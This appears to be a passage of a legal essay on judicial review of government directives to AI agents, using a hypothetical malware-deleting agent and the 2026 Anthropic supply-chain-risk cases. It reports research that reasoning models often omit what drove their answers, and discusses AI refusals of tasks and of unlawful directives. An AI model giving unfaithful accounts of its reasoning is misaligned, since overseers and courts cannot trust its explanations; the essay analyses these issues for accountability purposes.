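A company that supplies an AI system can usually show an injury when the government punishes it or cuts off its business, as Anthropic did in its 2026 suits. A supplier that the agency is paying for the malware operation has no such injury and has good reason to keep quiet. But Congress has given some companies a way to challenge the government. Under American surveillance law, a communications provider that is ordered to assist the government can contest the order. A provider later identified as Yahoo did so, and in 2008 a specialist appeals court accepted that it had standing but upheld the orders. Yahoo disclosed afterwards that the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. AI suppliers could have a similar right, and they might know more than anyone else outside the agency, because they can often see the configuration.

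States have money and lawyers, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court gave a state "special solicitude" when it complained that climate change was eroding its coastline. The Court has since been less receptive. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it refused to let two states challenge federal priorities for arresting immigrants, although the policy cost them money. A state generally cannot sue the federal government just to protect its citizens. It would have a stronger claim if it found infected computers in its own offices and sued as their owner.

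A senator who learned of the operation in a classified briefing and concluded that no statute allows it would almost certainly lack standing to sue. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six members of Congress could not challenge a law giving the President a line-item veto, which they had voted against, because the dilution of their power as legislators was not a personal injury. A whole chamber has a stronger claim. In 2020, the appeals court in Washington ruled that the House of Representatives had standing to enforce a subpoena against a former White House lawyer. But a majority of the chamber would have to support a lawsuit over a directive, and it often will not when it belongs to the President's party.

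### When the government works through a company

Instead of directing an AI system themselves, officials may be able to persuade its developer to do it. Suppose the agency, embarrassed by complaints after the malware operation, quietly asks a developer to stop its public chatbot from helping people investigate what happened to their files. An owner asks the chatbot for help and it refuses. To sue, she has to show that the agency caused the refusal.

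*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how difficult it is to establish standing. Two states and five social-media users said that federal officials had pressed platforms such as Facebook to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. Officials had contacted the platforms often, and sometimes angrily, but the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the challengers lacked standing. The platforms had begun restricting such posts before much of the pressure and had their own reasons for doing so. Each challenger had to connect a particular official's pressure on a particular platform to the later suppression of her own posts on that topic. She also had to show that this was likely to happen again and that an order against the officials would change what the platform did.

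The Court had been more receptive a few weeks earlier in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the National Rifle Association accused a New York insurance regulator of coercing insurers into dropping it. All nine justices held that the accusation, if true, described a violation of free speech. The association could describe a private meeting in which the regulator allegedly offered one insurer leniency for cutting its ties with gun groups, but an owner refused by a chatbot normally has nothing so specific to describe.

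AI could make the connection easier to prove. Nobody can test what a moderator would have done in 2021 without a call from the White House, but a developer can rerun a model with and without the sentence that the agency asked for. If the chatbot declines 3 of 100 test requests without the sentence and 90 of 100 with it, the sentence explains most of the refusals. The owner would need the developer's old configurations and messages to run that test, and courts rarely order such disclosure until a challenger has produced some evidence of standing.

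### Proving a secret

Secrecy can keep people from challenging the government in court even when it may well have harmed them. In 2008 Congress allowed intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without identifying each target to a judge. Lawyers, journalists and human-rights organisations challenged the law on the day it took effect, because they regularly spoke to people whom the agencies were likely to watch. The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) that they lacked standing to sue.

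The U.S. Supreme Court majority required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending" and said the challengers' claim rested on five guesses. The government would have to target their contacts, use this law instead of another power, get judicial approval for its procedures, succeed in collecting the contacts' communications, and collect the challengers' own among them. Some challengers had spent money on precautions such as travelling to talk in person, but the Court said that people could not manufacture standing by harming themselves out of fear. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the interceptions were as likely as most future events that common sense predicts.

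One of the majority's reasons was that the surveillance law authorised interception but did not require it, so the challengers could only speculate about how officials would use their discretion. That reasoning would help the malware owners, because a standing instruction to delete the malware wherever the agent finds it leaves much less to speculate about. An owner with a copy of the instruction and proof that her machine was infected could come close to showing that deletion was certain.

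Four months after *Clapper*, the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked an order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that it had standing and that Congress had never authorised the programme. Unlike the challengers in *Clapper*, the ACLU had a document to rely on, but it came from a leak for which prosecutors charged Snowden with crimes.

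The majority in *Clapper* offered some reassurance that courts could still review the surveillance, because the government must notify people before using the results against them in court. Later in 2013, the Justice Department acknowledged that it had not been giving that notice in cases where the surveillance had led to other evidence. The *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed in support of Anthropic, describes agencies withholding notice and using "parallel construction", in which investigators recreate the trail of evidence to hide where it began. Both are advocacy groups, and ACLU lawyers represented the losing side in *Clapper*. An AI agent would be good at parallel construction because it could find an innocent-looking route to the same evidence in minutes.

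Lawyers had suggested that the government could tell the judge in private whether it was watching the challengers. The majority in *Clapper* objected that a terrorist could then sue just to learn from the outcome whether he was a target. British law addresses this problem through the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, whose ruling on hacking warrants was at issue in *Privacy International*. Anyone who suspects surveillance can complain to the tribunal, which hears legal argument in public on assumed facts and inspects the agencies' records in private. If it finds nothing unlawful, it usually tells the complainant only that it has made no determination in her favour, so she doesn't learn whether anyone was watching her. In 2015 the tribunal found that GCHQ had kept Amnesty International's communications for longer than GCHQ's own rules allowed. Amnesty's American branch had been the lead challenger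 in *Clapper*.

### How evidence disappears

A challenger who establishes standing may still be denied the evidence. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold material from a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised the modern version in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after a military aircraft testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report, and the Air Force refused. The justices upheld the refusal without reading the report. In 2000, a daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy, which described maintenance failures and contained very little about the equipment.

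The state secrets privilege can cover facts that have already been reported publicly. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish investigation into his torture at a secret prison in Poland. Journalists and the European Court of Human Rights had already placed the prison there. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the government could still refuse to confirm the location, and that the contractors' testimony would amount to confirmation by the CIA itself. The government would probably raise the same objection if an owner tried to question engineers at the agency's AI supplier.

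The state secrets privilege can even cover what the challenger has already seen. An Islamic charity in Oregon received, by mistake, a classified document that apparently showed the government had listened to its calls. A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that the charity could use neither the document nor its staff's memories of it to prove standing under ordinary rules. The privilege can also end a case entirely. When the foundation behind Wikipedia challenged the National Security Agency's interception of internet traffic, the courts eventually dismissed the suit because the agency could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology expect the government to raise the same objections, first standing and then secrecy, if the military uses AI against Americans.

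Freedom of Information Act requests, the usual way to get government records, rarely help potential plaintiffs learn of a directive. The statute exempts properly classified material, and an agency may decline to say whether the records exist.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has advised the White House on national security law, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that national security agencies' use of AI makes it harder for Congress, the courts and the agencies' own lawyers to tell whether officials are acting lawfully. The two boxes are the agencies' secrecy and the AI systems themselves, whose outputs even their users often cannot explain.

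Classification and the model's opacity obstruct a court at different points. A standing instruction is ordinary text that any judge could read in five minutes, so of the two, only classification prevents her from finding out what officials ordered. Once she has the text, the model's opacity may prevent her from learning why the agent treated one folder as worthless and spared another.

### Making a directive discoverable

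The simplest improvement is to notify the people affected by a directive. Federal wiretap law already requires notice to the people named in a wiretap order, normally within 90 days after the tapping ends, though a judge can postpone it. When the FBI removed hackers' tools from hundreds of American servers in 2021 under a court's warrant, it tried to email the owners afterwards, or their internet providers when it could not find an address. An AI agent could give notice with almost no extra effort by leaving a note on each machine with the agency's name, the time and a list of every file deleted. Notice would not save anyone's files, but it would let two million people show that the government's action had affected them, which the challengers in *Clapper* could not do.

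Notice of a directive is only as reliable as the records behind it, which is a reason to keep a tamper-evident log. For each directive, the system would record the text, the time, the sender and which copies of the agent received it. A program would then compute a short fingerprint, known as a hash, from that entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If an official later changed one word in entry 40, the fingerprints for that entry and every later one would no longer match. The agency could send the newest fingerprint to a court clerk every hour. The clerk could not read the directives from it, but a judge who later obtained the log could check it against the clerk's fingerprints to see whether anyone had rewritten it. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described the method in 1991, and a company using their work began publishing fingerprints in the *New York Times* in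 1995.

A directive that nobody entered will not appear in such a log. An agency could run a second copy of the agent outside the logged system, or an official could phone the real instruction to an engineer, who then types a vaguer version. Developers could make omission harder by building the agent to refuse any instruction without a log entry and by having the supplier keep a matching log, but both measures depend on people whom the agency pays or commands.

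Somebody outside the agency also has to read the log, and security-cleared advocates could do this without making it public. In Britain a government law officer, usually the Attorney General, appoints "special advocates" who see secret evidence and argue for the excluded person. Once they have seen the evidence, they normally may not discuss it with that person. An owner's advocate could learn that the agency knew about the test deletions but be unable to ask the owner whether she had a backup. American judges have let cleared lawyers handle classified evidence in criminal trials and Guantánamo cases, so the practical difficulties are familiar. These lawyers can help only once a case exists, unless Congress allows them to start one.

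Congress could also give owners a right to sue, but under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) a breach of the statute would not be enough. An owner would also need to have suffered a concrete harm resembling one that courts have traditionally recognised. In that case, a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and federal law provided damages for careless reporting. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could recover for the careless reporting. The other 6,332 had misleading alerts in their files, but nobody outside the bureau had read them.

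If Congress promised $1,000 to every owner on the agency's target list, owners whose machines the agent entered could probably collect, because the intrusion resembles trespass, but owners whose machines were switched off that night probably could not. Congress also could not let every citizen challenge unlawful directives, because *Lujan* rejected a suit under a statute that let "any person" sue.

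A statutory right to information might support standing in more cases. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters had standing to seek records about a lobbying group's finances because a statute entitled them to the information and they wanted it to decide how to vote. If a law entitled owners to this information, an owner denied the log entry for her own machine would have a similar complaint and an obvious use for the entry. The government could still claim the state secrets privilege. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a statute letting judges examine surveillance records in private had not displaced the privilege, because Congress had not clearly said so. A law on AI logs would have to displace the privilege explicitly, and the government would probably argue that the Constitution does not let Congress do so.

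## How far would judges defer to officials about AI?

An owner who gets past standing and secrecy still has to persuade a judge to disagree with the agency. Officials will say that they know more than any judge about malware, foreign hackers and AI agents, and they will mostly be right. Judges respond to such claims by deferring, which means giving weight to an official's judgment in place of their own. How much they defer depends on whether the official was interpreting a statute, making a technical prediction or assessing a threat to the country. The malware operation involves all three kinds of judgment, and government lawyers would have good reason to obscure the differences.

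### What the statute means

Judges now defer least on the meaning of statutes. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), they accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A federal fisheries agency had required herring boats to pay up to $710 a day for the observers they carried, although the statute did not say whether the agency could charge them. Six justices held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency's view may still persuade them, particularly if the agency has held it consistently since Congress passed the law.

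Suppose Congress told the computer-security agency to "mitigate threats to critical infrastructure". Before 2024, government lawyers could have argued that "mitigate" was unclear, that it could reasonably be read to include deleting malware from private computers, and that the judge had to accept that reading. Now the judge must decide for herself whether the word allows officials to enter two million privately owned computers without the owners' permission. She might also apply *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance.

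Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still leave much of the choice to an agency, for instance by letting it take "appropriate" measures. The judge then determines the limits of that authority and whether the agency reasoned properly within them. Because AI changes every few months, legislators will probably use many words like "appropriate", so the end of *Chevron* may matter less for AI directives than it first seems.

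### Predictions about a machine

Even if the agency has the power to enter the computers, the owners can argue that it used the power carelessly. They would rely on *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), still the leading case on what makes a decision arbitrary or capricious. The government had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court set the cancellation aside because the government had not considered requiring airbags instead.

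In the malware case, suppose the agency claims in its memorandum that the deletion is harmless, but its own tests show the agent wrongly deleting personal files on ten of a thousand machines. The owners should win, because the memorandum contradicts the evidence. Now suppose the agency instead reports the tests, estimates that 20,000 owners will lose files, explains why it could not warn them, and concludes that an attack on hospitals would be worse. A judge would probably uphold that decision even if she would have decided differently, although the owners lose just as many files. Arbitrary-and-capricious review mainly requires an agency to acknowledge the evidence, so it prevents harm only if doing so sometimes changes officials' minds.

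Three weeks before *State Farm*, the Court had deferred much more to an agency in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release nothing harmful, although no permanent storage site existed. The justices upheld the assumption without dissent. They said judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science". The Commission's case was stronger because it had admitted the uncertainty and used the assumption for a limited purpose.

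An agency defending an AI directive would certainly cite *Baltimore Gas*, because the behaviour of a new model is at the frontier of science. But the rule depends on the agency having expertise in the subject. A computer-security agency that understands malware may know very little about how a model bought from a private supplier will interpret "avoid unnecessary damage". On that subject, a judge has less reason to trust the agency's judgment than the supplier's engineers or the agency's own test results.

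### Threats to the country

Judges defer most on national security. Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a nuclear submarine base in Washington State after the Navy denied him a security clearance because of past criminal convictions and other concerns. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review whether the denial was justified. The Court reasoned that deciding whom to trust with secrets means predicting a person's future conduct, and that an outside body cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. It added that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on military and national security affairs unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise.

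*Egan* concerned security clearances and an employment board, but government lawyers cite it to support much broader arguments. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court gave great weight to officials' view that even teaching a terrorist group to settle disputes peacefully would help it commit violence. The Court ruled against the challengers, but it also said that national security does "not warrant abdication of the judicial role", a sentence that challengers have quoted ever since.

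A judge in the malware case could defer to officials on some questions but not others. She would almost certainly accept their judgment that a foreign group was about to attack hospitals, because that is an assessment of a threat. She would have less reason to defer on whether the agent could tell a manuscript from malware, a question about software that the agency could have answered with a test. Whether Congress allowed the operation would be for her to decide. The owners' lawyers would want her to consider these questions separately. The government's lawyers would describe the whole operation as one urgent security decision, and a nervous judge might accept that description.

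Judges insist on fair procedure more readily than they question officials' assessment of a threat. On 18 August 2026, in a case brought by the Chinese technology company Hesai, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. The court left the label in place while officials reconsidered, and did not require them to reach a different decision.

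### An official's reasons and a model's

All of this assumes that somebody gave reasons. When an official does, a court can check them against the evidence, as the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Commerce Secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the answers to protect minority voters. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question almost from his first days in office and had looked for a department that would ask for it. Five justices concluded that his explanation was contrived and sent the decision back. They could do this because officials leave evidence of their reasons in drafts, emails, meetings and colleagues' memories.

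An AI model can write out its reasoning, but the text may omit what actually produced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a judge cannot tell from a fluent explanation whether it is accurate. Researchers can also trace some of the steps inside a model that lead to an answer, though not yet well enough to settle a lawsuit.

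Courts already review decisions without direct access to the decision-maker's thinking. Since the 1940s, the Supreme Court has discouraged lawyers from questioning officials about their private reasoning, and in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute over a motorway through a Memphis park, it told judges to examine the documents the official had when making the decision. If those documents don't explain the decision, a judge may require officials to testify. Testimony would help a court review the standing instruction to "go ahead where files are entangled", since the engineer who wrote it and the manager who approved it could both say what they knew. The agent couldn't usefully testify, but its behaviour is easier to test than a person's. An expert could give a copy of the agent the same folder a thousand times, changing only the dates on the files, and count how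 often it deleted the manuscript.

Judges have reacted differently to software that nobody could explain to them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a commercial risk score when sentencing a man, although the company kept its method secret, provided that the score came with written warnings and did not decide the sentence. A year later, a federal judge in Texas ruled in a case brought by the Houston Federation of Teachers. Houston's school district used secret software to rate teachers and could dismiss them for low scores. The judge let their due process claim go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check whether a score was right, and the district settled. In both cases a person made the final decision. An agent that deletes files by itself looks more like Houston's system would if it dismissed teachers without a person deciding.

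### Doubts about judges, and better records

Some judges have doubted that courts should examine technical evidence at all. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld limits on lead in petrol after working through a long and disputed scientific record. Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought review of such evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was dangerously unreliable. He wanted courts to make agencies use better procedures, so that rival experts would expose each other's mistakes before the agency decided. Judge Harold Leventhal answered that Congress had given judges the task, and they had to learn enough to tell whether an agency had reasoned sensibly.

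Leventhal's approach survived partly because the Supreme Court ruled out Bazelon's. In *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), it held that judges generally may not require agencies to follow procedures beyond those in the APA or another law. A judge can reject a thin explanation for an AI directive, but she cannot order the agency to test every directive on a thousand machines before issuing it. That requirement would have to come from Congress, the President, or the agency itself.

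Legal scholars disagree about how well ordinary judicial review will handle AI. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that an agency could satisfy a court by explaining what it had designed a system to achieve and how it had checked the results, helped by judges' habit of deferring on technical matters. This should reassure agencies more than the people affected, since an agency might pass review by describing its tests confidently. Ashley Deeks was more hopeful in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She thought judges could work out, case by case, what sort of explanation each use of AI requires, as they have done for other kinds of evidence.

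David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho doubted that lawsuits alone would catch a system's faults. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020), they proposed that agencies set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide, then compare those decisions with the system's. In the malware case, the agency could pick 2,000 infected machines at random, ask technicians which files to spare, and have the agent list the files it would delete without deleting them. At ten minutes a machine, forty technicians would need a little over eight hours. If the agent would have wrongly deleted files on 20 of the 2,000 machines, the agency would estimate that the full operation would wrongly delete files on 20,000 machines, with a plausible range from about 12,000 to 31,000.

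A judge can understand those numbers without knowing computer science. The numbers would also make it awkward for an agency to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the damage. The comparison works only if people can judge the cases reliably and the agency has time to ask them, and in a real emergency both conditions may fail. Technicians might also be too generous or too strict about what counts as a valuable file.

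A useful record for an AI directive would contain the exact standing instruction, the model's version and configuration, the test results, any warnings from the supplier, and a signed explanation of why the agency went ahead. Some of this is becoming routine. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to write an impact assessment, but it exempted national security systems. The malware agent might well be exempt, in which case its agency could give a judge a weaker record than other agencies would, despite having the strongest claim to deference.

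### A dispute over "all lawful uses"

In 2026, two courts had to decide how far to trust officials' claims about an AI model. Both cases concerned directives from the President and the Secretary of War telling agencies and contractors to stop using Anthropic's Claude. Neither court reviewed an instruction given to Claude, but these are the closest cases on deference because the government asked judges to accept its predictions about what a model might do.

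The facts come mainly from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was cleared for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of War asked for a new term letting it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for AI's surveillance capabilities.

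On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He said that otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th. President Trump posted his directive at 3:47 p.m. the next day, giving the military and some other agencies six months to switch. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

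Agencies obeyed the directive quickly. The government's purchasing agency suspended Anthropic's models that day, and the personnel office blocked Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything "ASAP". That Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The court later found that eight civilian agencies had ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products because of the President's directive, most within hours. None appears to have asked first whether the directive was lawful.

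Hegseth signed two formal designations on 3 March, under two statutes that let the Secretary exclude a risky supplier. As Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its opening brief, the separate statutes led to separate cases, and the statutes' wording mattered a great deal.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 (2010) | Section 4713 of title 41 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
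| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal trial court, Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

### The California judgment

The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco on 26 March, blocked the President's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. Both sides then agreed that Lin could decide the case on the written record, according to the legal journalist Parloff, who followed the hearing for Lawfare. She issued her 59-page final judgment on 27 August.

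Lin first had to decide whether there was a final action to review. The government argued that Hegseth could not have meant his ban on contractors literally, since he plainly had no power to impose it. Lin rejected this because an agency could then escape review by exceeding its powers. Hegseth had written that the decision was final, and contractors who ignored it risked losing military work. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban. Lin called it a close question whether Hegseth's instruction to designate Anthropic was itself final, and she left it open because the designation that followed was unlawful in any case.

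She called the administrative record for the designation "slim". The whole justification came from a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote it. The department's rules required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. The statute required officials to consider less intrusive measures and tell Congress why these would not work. Hegseth had written that none were reasonably available, but the record did not discuss any.

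Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off, or change its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector declared that this was impossible. They said that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, and that the model can be changed only by replacing it with a new version, which the department tests before approving. The government did not dispute this. It argued instead that AI is "opaque", so a future model could contain a hidden flaw that Anthropic had put there on purpose. Lin accepted that this was possible in theory. But the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, and the department had produced no evidence that its tests would miss such a flaw. Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in that the government no longer trusted it, and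 much of the stated distrust concerned what Anthropic had said to the press.

The government also argued, in the language of *Baltimore Gas*, that predicting supply-chain risk was within its special expertise. Lin answered that even with maximum deference she needed some articulable basis for suspecting sabotage, and she found none. Officials also did not behave as if they expected sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to treat it as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." That email was not in the administrative record. Lin admitted it as evidence of pretext, meaning that officials had given a reason that was not their real one, but said that the record alone would have been enough.

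She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. If warned, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote access in a single letter. The government asked her to send the designation back for better reasons while leaving it in force, as the D.C. Circuit had just done with Hesai. She refused because the designation was wrong in both substance and procedure, and the government had shown no harm from five months without it. She set it aside and approved a permanent injunction. The department remained free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

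Lin did reject Anthropic's claim that the President had no power to issue his directive, because passing references to procurement statutes did not show that he had clearly exceeded his authority. The same difficulty arose with *Dalton v. Specter*. One of the APA claims failed against five agencies, including the health department and NASA, because they had taken only interim steps. Anthropic had no evidence that four others, including the Social Security Administration, had taken part.

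### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the section 4713 designation without a trial court hearing it first. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. It did not rule on whether the designation was lawful, and described the questions as novel and difficult. It weighed financial harm to one company against making the military keep an unwanted AI supplier during an active conflict, and said it did "not lightly override" the department's judgments on national security. It also asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect a model before or after delivering it.

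The hearing on 19 May seemed to favour the government on deference. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas worrying that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department reconsidered the designation in early June and kept it.

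The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), published on 25 September, upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion that Katsas wrote and Rao joined. Their central argument was that "manipulate" includes deliberately shaping what a product will do, so Anthropic manipulates Claude's function when it trains Claude to decline certain tasks. The statute concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why. The majority therefore accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article in RedState, a conservative outlet that welcomed the result. Since Anthropic openly imposed restrictions, Katsas thought manipulation was a certainty rather than a risk.

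The majority also found "ample support" in the evidence. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority relied on times when Claude had declined tasks from government users, and on a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. Katsas concluded that the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage". The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could control a deployed model, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought training and possible updates gave the company enough influence.

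According to the National Law Review, the court accepted Hegseth's wish for a "clean break" rather than a less intrusive but slower and more expensive review of each system that used Claude. It held that notice after the exclusion satisfied due process because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. It also found no retaliation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing government work, and the majority concluded that the company was excluded for refusing to accept a contract term.

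Henderson would have read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it. Because the list begins with sabotage and malicious functions, she reasoned, the phrase refers to other hostile or deceptive acts. Openly telling a customer what a product will not do is neither hostile nor deceptive. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, and she did not believe Congress had intended this when it passed a law against sabotage.

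### Why the two courts disagreed

The wording of the statutes explains much of the result. The D.C. Circuit said that both decisions could stand, because "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility, while "any person" and "manipulate" need not. It accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. If the majority had heard the section 3252 case, it might well have set that designation aside too. No rule of deference settled this part, because after *Loper Bright* the judges had to interpret the statutes themselves, and Katsas and Henderson read the same sentence differently.

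But Lin would probably have struck down both designations. Her findings on retaliation and due process did not depend on the word "adversary", and section 4713 also requires officials to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. On these points the courts looked at much the same events but trusted officials to different degrees. Lin asked what the department had actually considered and found only an unsupported assertion, while the D.C. Circuit asked whether it was reasonable to want a clean break. Lin saw the contract talks and the public attacks as two separate tracks, one of them a punishment, whereas the majority took the talks as evidence that speech had not been the problem.

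The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin was judging a ban across the whole government and a boycott by every military contractor, announced in angry social-media posts. The D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower exclusion from the department's own supply chain, under a statute that allows shortened procedures when national security is urgent. A careful judge could find the ban and boycott retaliatory but the exclusion defensible. Politics is a less convincing explanation. President Biden appointed Lin and President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but the first President Bush appointed Henderson, who dissented.

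The courts also disagreed about what the opacity of AI implied. Lin thought that a danger common to every model could not justify singling out one company. The majority thought that Claude's refusals and the doubt over how it would perform were reasons to let the department protect itself. If judges generally followed the majority, they would defer more to officials as models became harder to understand. The malware owners could use the same point against the government, arguing that if an agency may exclude a model because nobody can be sure what it will do, it should have to justify releasing one on two million computers.

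Both decisions have drawn criticism. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the appeals court, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty about a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he agrees with her that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court has left contractors unsure what counts as a risk. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Such a company could "deny" the government access, and so might qualify as a supply-chain risk.

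Law-following AI might qualify too. Its supplier would have trained it to refuse unlawful directives, and under the majority's reading a good motive is no defence. The supplier could reply that refusing unlawful directives does not interfere with any lawful use. That would be true if the system never misjudged the law, but a real system would sometimes refuse a lawful directive by mistake. The department could cite those refusals as it cited Claude's.

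On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which listed the case as ongoing in November. The full court rarely grants such requests, though a dissent on an untested statute improves the odds. The National Law Review points out that the section 4713 designation remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in California. Military contractors must keep Claude out of work the designation covers, while Lin's judgment stops other agencies from carrying out the President's ban.

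## Can a court stop a directive before the AI carries it out?

Anthropic obtained its first injunction 27 days after President Trump's post. The order was still useful because much of what the company stood to lose was future business. The owners in the malware example would have only one night. If one of them learned in the afternoon that the agent would start at eleven, her lawyers would have to ask a judge to stop it before any court had decided whether the directive was lawful. American judges can issue such an order, but they have been reluctant to when officials say that delay would endanger the country, and in the closest historical case they ran out of time.

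### Emergency orders

The fastest order is a temporary restraining order. A federal judge can issue one within hours, even without hearing from the other side if sworn statements show that irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. An order issued that way normally lasts no more than 14 days. A preliminary injunction takes longer to get, because the judge hears both sides, but it can last until the case ends. A stay suspends a legal act or another court's order. Under the APA, a court can postpone an agency's action while it considers the case. An appeals court can also stay an injunction that a trial judge has just granted, and could do so within an hour.

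The main source for what a challenger must prove is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The challenger must be likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without a court order, the balance of hardships must favour her, and the order must be in the public interest. In *Winter*, conservation groups had persuaded lower courts to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, because the sound can injure whales and dolphins. The Navy maintained, according to the Court's summary, that 40 years of such training had produced no documented sonar injury to a marine mammal. The Court lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged because it thought the public interest in crews who could find enemy submarines outweighed any harm to the animals.

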